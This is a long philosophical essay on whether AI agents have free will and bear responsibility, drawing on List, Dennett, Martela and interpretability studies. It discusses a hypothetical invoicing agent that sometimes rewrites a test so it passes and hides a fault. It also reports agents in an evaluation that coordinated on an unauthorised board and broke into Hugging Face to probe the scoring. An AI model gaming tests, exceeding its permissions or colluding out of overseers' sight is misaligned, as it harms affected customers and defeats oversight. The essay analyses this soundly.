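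An exact replay doesn't show whether the program could have castled, because it will repeat every move of the game. We learn more by changing the seed or giving the program slightly more time. If it castles in 300 of 1,000 such games, it is able to castle in positions like this one, and its search happened to go elsewhere in the twelfth game. A second program, whose programmer forgot to include castling, would castle in none of the 1,000. An exact replay gives the same result for both programs, although the first may need only a longer search to castle and the second needs a new rule.

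Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, defend this use of "could" with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were. Taylor and Dennett take his claim to mean that he holes it in at least one possible world within a certain range. The range mustn't be too wide, because if it includes worlds in which a bad golfer has had years of lessons, everyone could have holed the putt. But they see no good reason to make it so narrow that it contains only exact copies of the actual world up to the moment of the putt.

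Austin says that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt he missed. This seems to support Taylor and Dennett, even though Austin was talking about exactly the same conditions, because any further experiment would be another putt under slightly different conditions, with flatter grass, for example. Except with machines, nobody has ever tested an ability in any other way.

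Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* objects that, on Taylor and Dennett's reading, "I could have done otherwise" means only that I could have if the past had been slightly different. The losing program could have castled if it had started from another seed, but it didn't. Taylor and Dennett can accept this and reply that this is the ability we care about. They have shown that it is real and measurable, but not that it is the ability a libertarian wants, which requires two possible futures from the same past.

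Taylor and Dennett admit that their account is also vague about how different the compared cases may be. For the invoicing agent, changing the seed is surely a small enough difference. Retraining the model, like the golf lessons, is too large a difference. A new sentence in the instruction is harder to classify, because it can give the agent a new reason to act.

### Possibility at the level of the agent

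List's account, which he set out in the journal *Noûs* in 2014 and later applied to AI, requires an agent to have alternatives in its actual situation, not only in similar ones. Whether it has them depends on how finely we describe the situation.

A micro-state is a complete description of a system in fine detail, such as every binary operation in a computer. A macro-state is a coarser description, in this case of what the agent believes, wants and is doing. Many different micro-states can realise the same macro-state, just as many arrangements of ink can spell the same word. List defines possibility separately for each level:

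- An outcome is possible relative to a *micro-state* if the system's rules allow it to follow from exactly that micro-state.
- An outcome is possible relative to a *macro-state* if the rules allow it to follow from at least one micro-state that realises that macro-state.

Suppose that in a simple system, the micro-states a1 and a2 both realise macro-state A. The system's rule always sends a1 to macro-state B and a2 to macro-state C. Each micro-state has only one possible successor, but A can be followed by B or C, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level.

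In the invoicing example, a1 might be the agent's complete state with seed 1 and a2 its state with seed 2. A is what they have in common: the agent wants the test to pass, believes the rounding is at fault and knows it could edit either the code or the test. B is repairing the code and C is rewriting the test, and relative to A the agent can do either.

Coarser descriptions don't always produce alternatives. If the rule sent both a1 and a2 to B, only B could follow A. Whether an agent has options therefore depends on its rule and on which micro-states realise its macro-state. List claims that we should use the macro-states that appear in our best explanation of the agent.

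This gives List a reply to the consequence argument. The complete past and the laws of nature may entail that the agent will repair the code, but the past described at the level of beliefs and goals does not. Unlike Taylor and Dennett, List doesn't need to imagine a different past at that level.

### Applying the accounts to the invoicing agent

The answers depend on how the firm runs the agent. It could use seed 1 every time or a new seed for each run. It could also set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). The table shows whether, on each account, the agent could have rewritten the test.

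| Setting | McCarthy | Taylor and Dennett | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 every time | Yes, because another command would have changed the test | Yes, because it rewrites the test from some other seeds | Yes, if the macro-state leaves out the seed and states with other seeds count as possible |
| New seed for each run | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if the macro-state leaves out the seed |
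| Greedy decoding | Yes, for the same reason | Only if some other small change leads it to rewrite the test | Only if the macro-state leaves out some other detail that can change the action |

The first row raises a problem for List. If the firm stores the seed in a settings file, a state with seed 2 seems to be a possible state of the system. If a programmer instead writes seed 1 permanently into the code, the seed is arguably part of the system's rule, and a2 is no longer one of its possible states. It would be strange if the agent's free will depended on where somebody stored a number. List could reply that other details, such as small differences in rounding, would still vary, but he would then need evidence that they can change what this agent does.

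With greedy decoding, the seed makes no difference, so a different choice would require some other change, such as different wording in the prompt. In the original example, at a temperature of 1, the score for "code" was higher than the score for "test" by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Writing "make the test pass" instead of "get the test to pass" would have changed the scores slightly, and a shift of more than 0.85 in favour of "test" would have reversed the choice. The agent's remark about hiding the fault raises the probability of "code" to 0.99 and its lead to about 4.6, so a change of wording after that remark is much less likely to reverse the choice.

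Whether the agent has alternatives under greedy decoding therefore depends on whether its macro-state includes the exact wording of the instruction. If the macro-state includes the wording, only one next token is possible, and the agent resembles List's chess computer. But if both wordings express the same goal, the difference between them isn't part of what the agent wants or believes, and a bookkeeper explaining the repair would not mention it.

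The agent's macro-state should probably include anything that affects its reasons, such as how it interprets the instruction, what it has found in the files and what it has noted in its log. It should also include any numbers inside the model that turn out to represent beliefs or goals, even if they never appear in the log. The seed and the last digits of the scores don't represent anything to the agent, so they belong only to the micro-state. As engineers learn more about what a model's internal numbers represent, they may have to add detail to its macro-state, and some apparent alternatives could disappear.

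### Whether the openness is only ignorance

McCarthy also describes a program at several levels, but he draws a more modest conclusion. "Superhuman Martians" could predict a chess program's move from the electronics, and someone with less computing power could predict it by running a copy of the program. A human player may rule out the disastrous moves but not be able to tell which of two good ones the program will make. McCarthy calls this player's view a non-deterministic *approximation* to a deterministic system. On that description, the two moves seem open only because the player knows too little.

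The same may be true of the invoicing agent. The engineer who knows the seed can work out that the agent will repair the code, so "it could do either" may only mean that the bookkeeper can't tell which it will do. Similarly, the description "a letter from the tax office" fits both a refund and a demand, but the contents are already fixed before the bookkeeper opens the letter.

List can answer that the letter's contents are a fact at the same level as the description, which anyone could learn by reading the letter, so the description was incomplete without them. In the agent's case, a complete account of its beliefs and goals might still leave both actions open. The engineer can know the seed and still accept that no belief or goal settles what the agent will do. List adds that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another, and that this applies to people as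 much as to machines.

An open outcome is different from a random one. The computer scientist Aaronson points out in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* that computer science has ideas of non-determinism that don't involve probabilities. The most basic case is an algorithm whose input nobody knows in advance, so the programmer has to provide for every possible input without saying how likely each one is. Similarly, List's macro-state A leaves both B and C open without giving either a probability. But Aaronson's example depends on an input that nobody yet knows, so it doesn't by itself answer the objection about ignorance.

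List's answer shows that macro-level openness can be more than a gap in someone's knowledge, but not that it is enough for a real choice. The seed exists even though it isn't a belief or a goal, the agent didn't choose it, and together with everything else it determines the result. An incompatibilist will say that a fact can take away the agent's options even if it isn't part of an explanation of the agent's reasons. List has to deny this, so they disagree about what we should mean by an agent's options, and more facts about the program won't resolve that disagreement.

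### Coins, weather and control

Coin tosses and the weather are also open in List's sense. The description "the coin is spinning" is consistent with both heads and tails, although the exact spin may determine the result. A forecaster's description of today's air pressure and temperature may be consistent with both rain and sunshine tomorrow. If alternative possibilities are no more than this, they don't seem to matter much.

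List can accept the comparison, since he also requires intentional agency and causal control, and a coin has no goals. But the same openness that gives the agent alternatives may weaken its control. On List's account, a goal that causes an action should also produce it in other similar circumstances. In the toy example, the agent has the same goals in every run, yet a quarter of the seeds lead to a rewritten test. So the goals don't reliably produce the repair, and the seed determines which runs end in it. This resembles the luck objection to libertarianism, even though everything here is deterministic.

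List might say that the agent has alternatives and control at different times. Before the agent forms an intention, both actions are open. Once it has written that it will correct the rounding, the intention controls the edits that follow, and nearly every seed leads to the repair. This would give the agent good control over carrying out its decision, but it wouldn't explain how the agent controlled which decision it made.

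List's drink example makes the problem clearer. He predictably orders a soft drink but says that he could choose otherwise. Suppose his macro-state includes his dislike of alcohol, and every micro-state that realises that macro-state leads to a soft drink. Then he can't order wine, by the definition of macro-level possibility. To say that he can, List has to claim either that a few of those micro-states lead to wine or that his preferences aren't part of the state that fixes his options.

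The first claim would make his freedom depend on rare lapses. The second fits decision theory better, because economists usually list someone's options separately from her preferences. It would also give the agent alternatives under greedy decoding, since a system in the same situation with different goals might rewrite the test. But then "could" means something close to what McCarthy meant by "can", which describes the options available to anything in the agent's place, whatever its goals.

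### Choosing the level of description

A critic may also say that we can get any answer we like by choosing a suitable macro-state. If we describe a thermostat only as "a thermostat in a house", it could turn the heating on or off, but if we add the room temperature and the dial setting, it can do only one of these.

McCarthy and Hayes faced the same worry, because what an automaton can do depends on how we divide the world into automata. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that after the meeting it will interact only with its own body. McCarthy and Hayes argue that few systems can be divided into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so if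 one division works, a very different one is unlikely to work as well. They conclude that our usual division into separate people and things is almost certainly objectively better than the alternatives.

List could use a similar argument for macro-states. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals aren't arbitrary if they explain a lot of behaviour with little information and most other coarse descriptions don't. This argument works well for the thermostat, because "a thermostat in a house" explains almost nothing about when the heating comes on. But McCarthy and Hayes were counting ways to divide a system into parts, while List needs a reason to leave out particular details, so their argument supports his only by analogy.

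The seed is hard to leave out of the explanation. In the toy example, a bookkeeper who knows only the agent's goals and predicts a repair will be right for 75% of the seeds. If she also knows the seed, she can be right every time. Since the seed is just one small number, an explanation that includes it might seem, by List's own standards, more accurate and barely more complex. List can reply that the number is useless without the rest of the calculation. To learn anything from "seed 1", the bookkeeper would have to run the generator and the whole model, and she would then no longer be explaining the repair by the agent's reasons. Knowing the seed also wouldn't help her predict what the agent will do with next month's invoices if that run uses a new seed.

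This is a good reason to leave the seed out of an explanation in terms of goals, but it also shows how much List's answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. The seed matters to an engineer who has to reproduce one particular fault, but not to the bookkeeper, who wants to know whether to trust the agent.

### What each side would have to show

McCarthy's definition needs the least defence because it gives a definite answer once we decide where to disconnect the agent. Basing free will on it would require showing that the options an agent has because of its position are also up to the agent. McCarthy's requirement that the program compare its options helps, but the comparison still has only one possible result.

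Taylor and Dennett would have to say which changes are small enough to count, without choosing them to get the answer they want. One way is to fix the changes before testing. The firm could list a hundred wordings of the same instruction and a hundred seeds, run the agent on all 10,000 combinations and count how often it rewrites the test. If it never does, even under greedy decoding and with similar faults in other files, it probably could not have done so in Taylor and Dennett's sense, although McCarthy would still say that it can.

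List has more to prove because he makes a stronger claim. He needs a reason for leaving the seed out of the agent's macro-state that doesn't depend on wanting the agent to have options. He also has to explain how the agent's goals can control which option it takes while leaving the others open. An engineer could support his view by finding two micro-states with the same beliefs and goals that lead to different actions. But if every difference in action came with a difference in belief or goal, the agent would have no alternatives at List's level unless he left its goals out of the macro-state.

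Incompatibilists can't rely on the exact replay alone. It shows only that the program is deterministic, and compatibilists already agree that the agent would repair the code every time. Incompatibilists have to show that free will requires a different result to be possible in that replay, even though the agent's reasons would be exactly the same. Kane tries to do this with his idea of ultimate responsibility.

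## Whether present AI agents meet the three conditions

List set out criteria for free will in AI without claiming that any existing system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, thinks some already do. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) argues that agents built on language models have what he calls functional free will.

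Functional free will combines Dennett's intentional stance with List's conditions. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela explains that a system has functional free will if an outside observer must assume that it makes free choices in order to understand what it does. He distinguishes this from physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would change the physical chain of causes. He doesn't claim that AI agents have physical free will or that they are conscious.

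### Voyager and Spitenik

Martela's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, in which players dig up materials and make things from them. A language model proposes a task, writes a short program to carry it out and runs it in the game. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. Voyager saves working programs in a library of skills and reuses them later. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agents like this as running a loop in which they set a goal, plan, act, reflect on the result and revise.

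Suppose Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and comes across some stone. It could make a better pickaxe, look for food or explore a cave, and it starts on the pickaxe. The natural explanation is that it wanted a better tool, could have done something else, and dug up the stone because of the task it had set itself. Martela thinks any workable explanation of Voyager's behavior will look like this. If he is right, Voyager meets all three conditions.

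Causal control is unusually easy to check in Voyager, because its intentions are sentences that an engineer can edit. Just before the model writes its program, an engineer could replace "make a stone pickaxe" with "catch a fish". Voyager would then presumably go fishing instead of digging up the stone. This would satisfy List's first counterfactual, which requires that Voyager wouldn't dig up the stone without the intention to make a pickaxe. The second requires that, with the original intention, Voyager would still try to make the pickaxe in similar circumstances, for example if the stone lay behind a hill. Its persistence after errors is some evidence that it would.

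This is good evidence that Voyager controls how it carries out a task, but weaker evidence about how it picks one. The developers prompt it to discover as many different things as it can, and the model then proposes the next task. To show that this larger goal controls the choice of task, the engineer would have to change the prompt as well, perhaps to "stay safe", and see whether Voyager started proposing to build walls and shelters.

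Martela's conclusion is also stronger than List's test requires. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says of the latest agents that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict them. A programmer can explain some of what Voyager does without mentioning goals. For instance, it tries again after an error because it is programmed to. But that explanation is the same whether Voyager is making a pickaxe or catching a fish, so knowing its current task is more useful for predicting where it will go next. For this purpose, the explanation in terms of goals is probably much better, even if it isn't the only one possible.

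Martela's other example, Spitenik, is an assassin drone he invented, with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. It shows what his theory implies for a dangerous machine, but it can't be evidence that real drones meet the conditions, because Martela made up its behaviour. Only Voyager is left to support his claim that his conclusions apply broadly to current agents that use language models. It is limited evidence for that claim because it is one agent in one game, where the rules are simple and mistakes have minor consequences.

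List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, though he doesn't share its focus on current systems. He also wouldn't distinguish functional from physical free will, because the distinction could make functional free will sound inferior. He thinks free will exists only at the level of beliefs, goals and choices, so he doesn't think there is a physical kind that AI could lack.

### Porter's moral dilemmas

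An earlier attempt relied on what language models write about their own choices. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave moral dilemmas to four leading models of the time (ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus). Using a standard taken from Dennett, Porter examined whether the models weighed options, kept to their values and responded to new reasons.

Each model had to imagine a self-driving car that must either hit two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its only passenger. The model scored each outcome from −100 (extremely undesirable) to +100 (extremely desirable) and then chose. All four sacrificed the passenger. Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, and all four chose to hit the pedestrians instead. Next, Porter raised the number of pedestrians until each model sacrificed its mother, and repeated this with friends pleading with the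 model about its decision. Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions for inconsistencies.

| Model | Pedestrians before it sacrificed its mother | With friends pleading | Disagreed with an earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No |

The models' choices depended on the facts of the case, which is some evidence that they respond to reasons. But language models have no mothers, and their training data contain many discussions of similar dilemmas, so they could give sensible answers by continuing the text as people usually would, without wanting anyone to live.

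The scores also don't look like stable desires. Claude Sonnet 3.5 rated the deaths of two pedestrians at −80 when the passenger was a stranger but at +20 when the passenger was its mother, as if their deaths had become slightly desirable. It rated killing 20 people at −80 and killing 500 at −90. In the last dilemma, ChatGPT-4 gave both options −100 and still chose between them, while o1-preview gave one option −175, well outside the scale. A person might not score such outcomes much better, but we wouldn't treat her scores as the cause of her choice either.

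Porter recorded each score and the choice that followed but didn't change the scores to see whether the choices changed. Editing a model's −80 to −20 before it chose would have directly tested causal control. The experiment also didn't test List's second condition, alternative possibilities. Porter set the temperature to zero to make the models deterministic, which suits Dennett's account, since that account doesn't require alternatives.

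The final review is the weakest evidence. Porter asked the four models to find inconsistencies, and when all of them found some, Porter concluded that they had experienced cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of a conflict between what one does and what one values. But a model trained to follow instructions will probably produce some self-criticism when a prompt asks for it. Porter's hypothesis was also hard to refute. It would have failed if the models' decisions had stayed the same throughout, but if a model gave way to its friends and then regretted it, both the giving way and the regret counted as support. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering its architecture as well as its behaviour, and Porter had evidence only of the models' behaviour.

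### Beliefs, preferences and goals

Fluent answers would be stronger evidence of belief if they came from internal states that stay the same when someone rewords the question. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that language models may well have beliefs, but their experiments show that these are hard to detect. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), they tested methods meant to detect, from a model's internal numbers, whether the model took a statement to be true. The methods failed in very basic ways. For example, one that worked on a set of statements could do badly when "not" was added to them. The models may still have had beliefs that these methods didn't reliably detect.

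More encouragingly, Gurnee and Tegmark found units in language models that encode places and times. But a model can contain information that has no effect on what it does.

Preferences can be tested for consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking better than those of smaller ones. This finding fits List's definition of a desire as a ranking of states. But the models were only answering questions, and an agent that ranks honest accounts above quick results in a survey may not act on that ranking when carrying out a task.

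Research on goal-directedness looks at what a system does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a definition from Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because if someone connects its "heating" wire to a cooler, it will go on making a cold room colder. The firm could check the invoicing agent by having a separate program restore every edited test overnight and telling the agent about it. If the agent had been rewriting tests only to get them to pass, it should stop, because that no longer works. If it carried on, it would look more like a system repeating a familiar response.

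Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. They tested each model on the parts of a task and, from those results, estimated how well it could do on the whole. If a model's skills would let it score 80 points but it scores 60, the missing 20 points reflect a lack of persistence or effort rather than of skill. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short in this way. Prompts that urged them to try harder made only a moderate difference, and each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task.

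These results are evidence that the models have a limited kind of agency. A bookkeeper who works at three quarters of her ability is still an agent, so falling short doesn't disqualify the models. Their consistency also counts in their favor on List's view, which requires fairly stable states. But the experimenters supplied the goals, so the results don't show that the models would pursue any goal for long without being told to.

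### Changing what a model represents

To test causal control, researchers have to change an internal state and see whether the action changes with it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on a belief-like state in a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could work out from the model's internal numbers which discs were where. They then altered those numbers to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour, and the model's predictions of the next move shifted to fit the altered board. Over 1,000 such changes, the average number of errors about which moves were legal on the new board fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1.

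A later experiment did the same with something closer to an intention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, wrote rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before the model began the second line, it had an internal state that represented "rabbit", the word that line ended with. When they suppressed that state, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they replaced it with a state for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

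This matches List's two counterfactuals quite closely. Without the state for "rabbit", the model didn't write the line about a rabbit. Testing the second counterfactual requires producing the same kind of state elsewhere. When the researchers inserted planned words into 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. That is well below 100%, but people don't carry out every intention either. The researchers had to change low-level numbers, but the useful description of what they changed was a single word. List would expect this if the difference-making causes are at the level of representation.

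Planning a rhyme is very different from caring about honest totals, however. The researchers also say that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found a reason to be careful with logs, too, because a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The invoicing agent's remark that changing the test would only hide the fault could be just as wrong about what led to the repair.

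An engineer could look for a state that represents hiding a fault, suppress it, and see whether the agent rewrites the test instead of repairing the code. She would also need to suppress an unrelated state of similar strength, because damaging a program at random can change its behaviour too. If only the first change made the agent rewrite the test, and the agent could still write good code, she would have strong evidence that a concern about hiding the fault had led it to repair the code.

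### Comparing agents with devices

List's requirement that an explanation in terms of agency be clearly superior is vague. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate which explanation is better. It compares a device description, which specifies the output that follows each input, with an agent description, which specifies the system's goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for achieving it.

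Both descriptions give a probability to everything the system has done so far. If we start with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent) = probability of the record if it is an agent ÷ (probability if it is an agent + probability if it is a device)

Suppose the invoicing agent has done eight jobs, each of a different kind, and in each it had to change either the code or the test. Sometimes the test really was at fault. In the simple version that Orseau and colleagues use for their experiments, a device has a separate response to each situation, so we can't use its response in one to predict its response in another. Each choice then has a probability of 1/2, and the whole record has a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1/256.

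An agent that wants correct totals should change whichever file is wrong, apart from the occasional slip. We don't know how often it slips, so we treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of a particular record with n jobs and k slips is then 1 divided by the product of n + 1 and the number of ways to place k slips among n jobs. For eight jobs with no slips, that is 1/9. For eight jobs with one slip, which could fall on any of the eight, it is 1/(9 × 8), or 1/72.

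| Record of eight jobs | Probability if an agent | Probability if a device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different, no slips | 1/9 | 1/256 | 97% |
| All different, one slip | 1/72 | 1/256 | 78% |
| All different, four slips | 1/630 | 1/256 | 29% |
| All the same kind, no slips | 1/9 | 1/9 | 50% |

The last row shows why a long run of identical successes isn't good evidence of agency. A device quickly learns one fixed response, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Thermostats are on the borderline because a switching rule describes them about as simply as a goal does. A stone is better described as a device, because even if we said it wanted to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the enormous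 list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device.

Orseau and colleagues also let an agent's goal change at any step, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so rare changes count only slightly against describing a system as an agent, while constant changes count heavily against it. That seems the right way to treat language models whose aims change with every prompt, because goals explain hardly anything if each task needs a new one.

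Keshet objects that probabilistic input-output mappings fully characterise how a language model works. In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, such a mapping is a device description. But every agent in that framework also has a device description, since anything that acts has some pattern of outputs for its inputs. Having one therefore can't show that a language model isn't an agent, and we still have to ask whether the device description or the agent description is better.

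The answer depends on which devices we allow. A critic could add one that follows the rule "change whichever file is wrong". It would predict the eight jobs as well as the agent does, and the 97% would fall to about 50%. Counting the length of every possible program wouldn't fully solve this. If we don't penalize computing time, a device can contain a general program that works out what any agent would do, so it needs only a limited amount of extra description to imitate one. If we do penalize it, agents get an unfair advantage, because the framework doesn't count the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping the agents to compensate, and they accept that the result is relative to the observer.

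So the calculation makes List's comparison more precise but not objective. It also uses only behaviour, so the car that List would suspect of only looking like an agent, because it ran on an enormous set of fixed responses, could still score close to 100%. An engineer would also need experiments like those on Othello and rhyme to find out whether the goal is really in the system.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

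In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

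METR explained the attack by saying that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is the kind of explanation List has in mind, and it is contrastive, as he recommends, because it accounts for why the agents did one thing *rather than* another. Agents that wanted the answers should lose interest once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring should keep looking until they knew what earned points, even after finding the answers.

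Some non-agential accounts of the attack are better than a complete record of the arithmetic in 1,200 agents, which would be useless as an explanation. One would treat the attack as a contagion, in which each message about it made similar text more probable in the agents that read the board. This might explain how many agents joined better than a motive can. Even if all 1,200 wanted to understand the scoring, that would not explain why about 500 took no part, but the messages they had read may explain it.

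Contagion doesn't explain as well what the agents were looking for. A critic could point to training instead, since training that rewarded high scores may have strengthened any behaviour that revealed how scoring works. But this mostly explains how the agents came to have the goal of finding out how scoring works, as a childhood of poverty might explain why someone is careful with money. The training history replaces the goal as an explanation only if it predicts the agents' actions equally well without reference to what they were trying to achieve.

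The motive therefore seems to better explain what the agents attacked, while contagion may better explain how many of them did. METR was right to word its explanation cautiously, because the agents' written reasoning may not have matched what drove them. OpenAI could test the explanation by repeating the evaluation in a sealed environment and fully explaining the scoring to half the agents in advance. If METR is right about the motive, far fewer of those agents should attack. If they attack just as often, the original agents probably had a different motive, or no stable one. OpenAI would also have to limit what the agents could read from each other, because contagion could hide the effect.

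### Results that would count for and against

Voyager and the experiments on internal states make it reasonable to treat some present systems as agents within a narrow task. There is much weaker evidence that one goal persists across different tasks and controls what an agent does in all of them. The invoicing agent would be a good subject for testing this, because the firm can copy it, reword its instructions and examine its internal states.

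| Condition | Would count in favour | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | It goes on protecting correct totals when the wording, the files and the tools change | It protects them only when the prompt mentions honesty |
| Alternative possibilities | States with the same beliefs and goals lead to different actions | Every difference in action comes with a difference in its beliefs or goals |
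| Causal control | Suppressing the state that represents its goal changes the action, and restoring the state brings the action back | Its action stays the same whatever happens to that state |
| Better explanation | Its goal predicts new kinds of jobs better than a simple rule does | A rule such as "make the fewest edits" predicts them equally well |

Too much of the variation required in the second row would weaken the control required in the third. List doesn't say how much variation his conditions allow, so researchers would have to choose and defend a figure before looking at the results.

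Failure on one task would be weak evidence, since people also act out of habit and misreport their reasons. But if engineers tried several good methods on several agents and never found a goal-like state whose removal changed more than a single sentence, List would have little reason to say that such agents control what they do. If they found such a state and it also guided the agent in tasks it had never seen, a critic could still say that the goal came from training or that the agent feels nothing, but could no longer say that the agent's goals were only a reader's interpretation of the log.

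## What free will in AI would mean for responsibility

Suppose engineers find that the invoicing agent meets all of List's conditions for free will. It then rewrites a test to hide a fault, and the firm overcharges 400 customers. On List's view, even if the agent freely chose to hide the fault, it doesn't follow that the agent is to blame, though many people would draw that conclusion.

### Why free will is not enough

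List treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps explain what a system does. Moral responsibility is normative, because it concerns what praise, blame or punishment is appropriate. He thinks responsibility requires both free will and moral agency, which includes moral cognition, such as understanding that an action is wrong. Great apes largely lack moral cognition, so he thinks they can be free but not blameworthy.

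A six-year-old who takes a toy from a shop seems to meet all three of List's conditions, since she wants the toy, could leave it on the shelf and takes it because she wants it. But hardly anyone would want a court to convict her, because she doesn't yet understand what is wrong with theft. A sleepwalker has a different excuse, since he doesn't choose to do anything.

Psychologists test children's moral understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but talking in class would be fine. The firm could run a similar test by telling the agent that the manager has dropped two rules, one about date formats and one against hiding errors from customers. If the agent changed the dates at once but objected to hiding errors, that would be a little evidence of moral cognition. The evidence would be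 stronger if the agent also refused to hide errors when nobody had asked for its opinion.

### Whether free will without responsibility matters

Dennett held that the free will worth wanting is the kind that supports moral responsibility. By that standard, an ape's capacity to choose is at most part of free will. His dispute with List is partly about words, because the two could agree on everything the ape can do and agree that blaming it is pointless. But they also disagree about whether the ape's capacity is important enough to be called free will.

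One reason to think so is that moral training can change what a model does only if the model's goals control its actions, which is one of List's conditions for free will. Without that control, a developer could easily teach a model to write that hiding faults is wrong, but the lesson wouldn't change what the model does. List similarly describes free will as a basic capacity without which moral agency "could not get off the ground". He adds that people who work on ethical AI are in effect trying to build moral agents, so systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

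List defends his modest definition by pointing to judges, but judges care about free will because they have to decide who is responsible, so they don't need to know whether an ape acts freely. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects more sharply that List confuses functional autonomy with "responsibility-bearing free will" and so inflates the concept. List can answer that he explicitly says free will is not enough for responsibility. But many people who hear that a machine has free will are likely to conclude that it can be blamed, so anyone who reports such a finding should deny this at the same time.

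### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named another problem in a 2004 paper that List cites, *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict everything it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
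4. The machine isn't responsible either.

Nobody is responsible for that harm. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

The invoicing agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so it learns less then than the machines Matthias had in mind. But its developer can't predict everything it learned in training, so the argument still applies.

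The first step is the easiest to attack because it doesn't specify how much people must be able to predict. We blame a haulier who sends out a lorry with worn tyres when it skids, because he could predict that it might, even though he couldn't predict where. A firm that lets an agent edit tests can foresee that it may edit one to hide a fault, even if nobody can predict which one. The gap is therefore widest when a machine causes a new kind of harm. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer can plausibly claim that it never imagined an agent breaking into another organisation's computers.

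Free will in List's sense wouldn't be enough to close the responsibility gap, since an agent could have it and still be no more blameworthy than an ape. If the agent also had moral agency, the fourth step might be false, because the agent itself could be to blame. But it would still have no money to repay the 400 customers.

### "The system decided, not us"

Some people worry more that companies will blame the machine than that nobody will be to blame. According to *The Pragmatist Approach*, List's conditions would let developers claim that "the system decided, not us", which it calls "algorithmic responsibility evasion". On this view, responsibility stays with designers, operators and institutions until there are conscious systems that can revise their own values.

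At least one company has tried to hold its AI responsible for a mistake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral in 2022, that he could pay full fare and claim a discount afterwards. When he asked for the discount, the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

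A claim can be true even if companies may misuse it, and the excuse doesn't follow from List's theory anyway. An agent that chooses freely but has no moral understanding is like the six-year-old in the shop. Her choice doesn't excuse the adult who sent her in alone, and he may be more to blame *because* she could choose.

Blaming the machine would be a more serious excuse if it had full moral agency, but still a poor one as long as its developer could restore or retrain the model. We don't usually blame parents when their forty-year-old son commits fraud, because he knew what he was doing and the choice was his. A developer might say the same of a machine that understood right and wrong, but the developer would have far more control over the machine than the parents have over their son.

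### Martela's dog and its owner

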